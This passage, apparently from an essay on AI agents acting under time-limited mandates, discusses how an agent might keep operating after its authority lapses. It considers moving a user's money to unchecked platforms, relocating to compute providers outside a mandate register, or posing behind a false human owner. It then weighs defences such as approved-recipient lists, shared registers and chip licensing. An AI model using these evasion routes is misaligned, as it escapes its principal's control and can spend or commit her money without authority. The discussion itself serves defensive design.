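Long chains are risky for another reason. Tomašev and colleagues worry that each agent will pass on any instruction that looks acceptable, without asking whether it still makes sense. The fourth agent in a chain may know nothing about Elena, only that it received a valid request. Limiting chains to one or two steps would make them easier to check but would rule out some useful specialists.

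The rule on sub-delegation does not cover contracts. If the agent signs up for a year of market data on 29 June, Elena may owe the fee even though both agents lose their authority the next day. A ban on anything that runs past the end date would prevent this, but it would also rule out ordinary contracts such as annual home insurance. She could instead limit the total that the agent may leave outstanding at the end of a term, to €1,000 for example, and approve anything larger herself. The bank can enforce this limit only for payments it knows about in advance, so it would miss contracts that suppliers bill later.

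### Banks, platforms and chips

When Section 702 was about to expire, two senators asked the government to look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. An agent that loses its authority in one place might also try to continue elsewhere. It could move Elena's money to a trading platform that never checks mandates, or move itself to a company that will run any program for a fee.

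The first defence is to limit where Elena's money can go. Her bank can pay only recipients she has approved, and she can approve only institutions that check whether her agent's mandate is current. While the money stays with those institutions, an agent whose mandate has lapsed can keep running but cannot spend it. This is the strongest protection against evasion, but it does not protect money that has already left, and one careless approval can undo it. A short list of approved institutions may also keep Elena from getting better terms elsewhere.

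Companies that rent out computing power could similarly ask for a current mandate before they run an agent, and stop the agent when the mandate lapses. They would need a shared register of mandates, and some would refuse to join because they want the business or because their country's law doesn't require it. An agent with its own income, or with a false human owner, would look for a company that hadn't joined.

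Licensing computing hardware could constrain companies that ignore the register. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (James Petrie, 2024) proposes that an AI chip should work only with a licence from a regulator. Each licence would cover a limited amount of computing, after which the chip's owner would need another. Petrie thinks a software update might be enough to add this restriction to some existing chips, although someone with physical access and expensive equipment could still defeat it.

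Petrie designed the scheme to control the training of powerful models, and it is too broad to enforce Elena's end date. Her agent shares its chips with thousands of other customers' agents, so a regulator that withheld a licence to stop hers would stop theirs too. A regulator could use licences indirectly, by renewing a data centre's licence only if an inspection showed that the operator stops agents whose mandates have lapsed. Even this would not cover smaller models, because they run on ordinary computers.

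A hardware licence must also be renewed, and far more is at stake than in Elena's renewal. An official who missed a renewal date could halt every agent in a data centre, including those that pay people's rent, and a government could threaten to halt them deliberately. Regulators would therefore need to allow a grace period and an independent appeal before any chips stopped.
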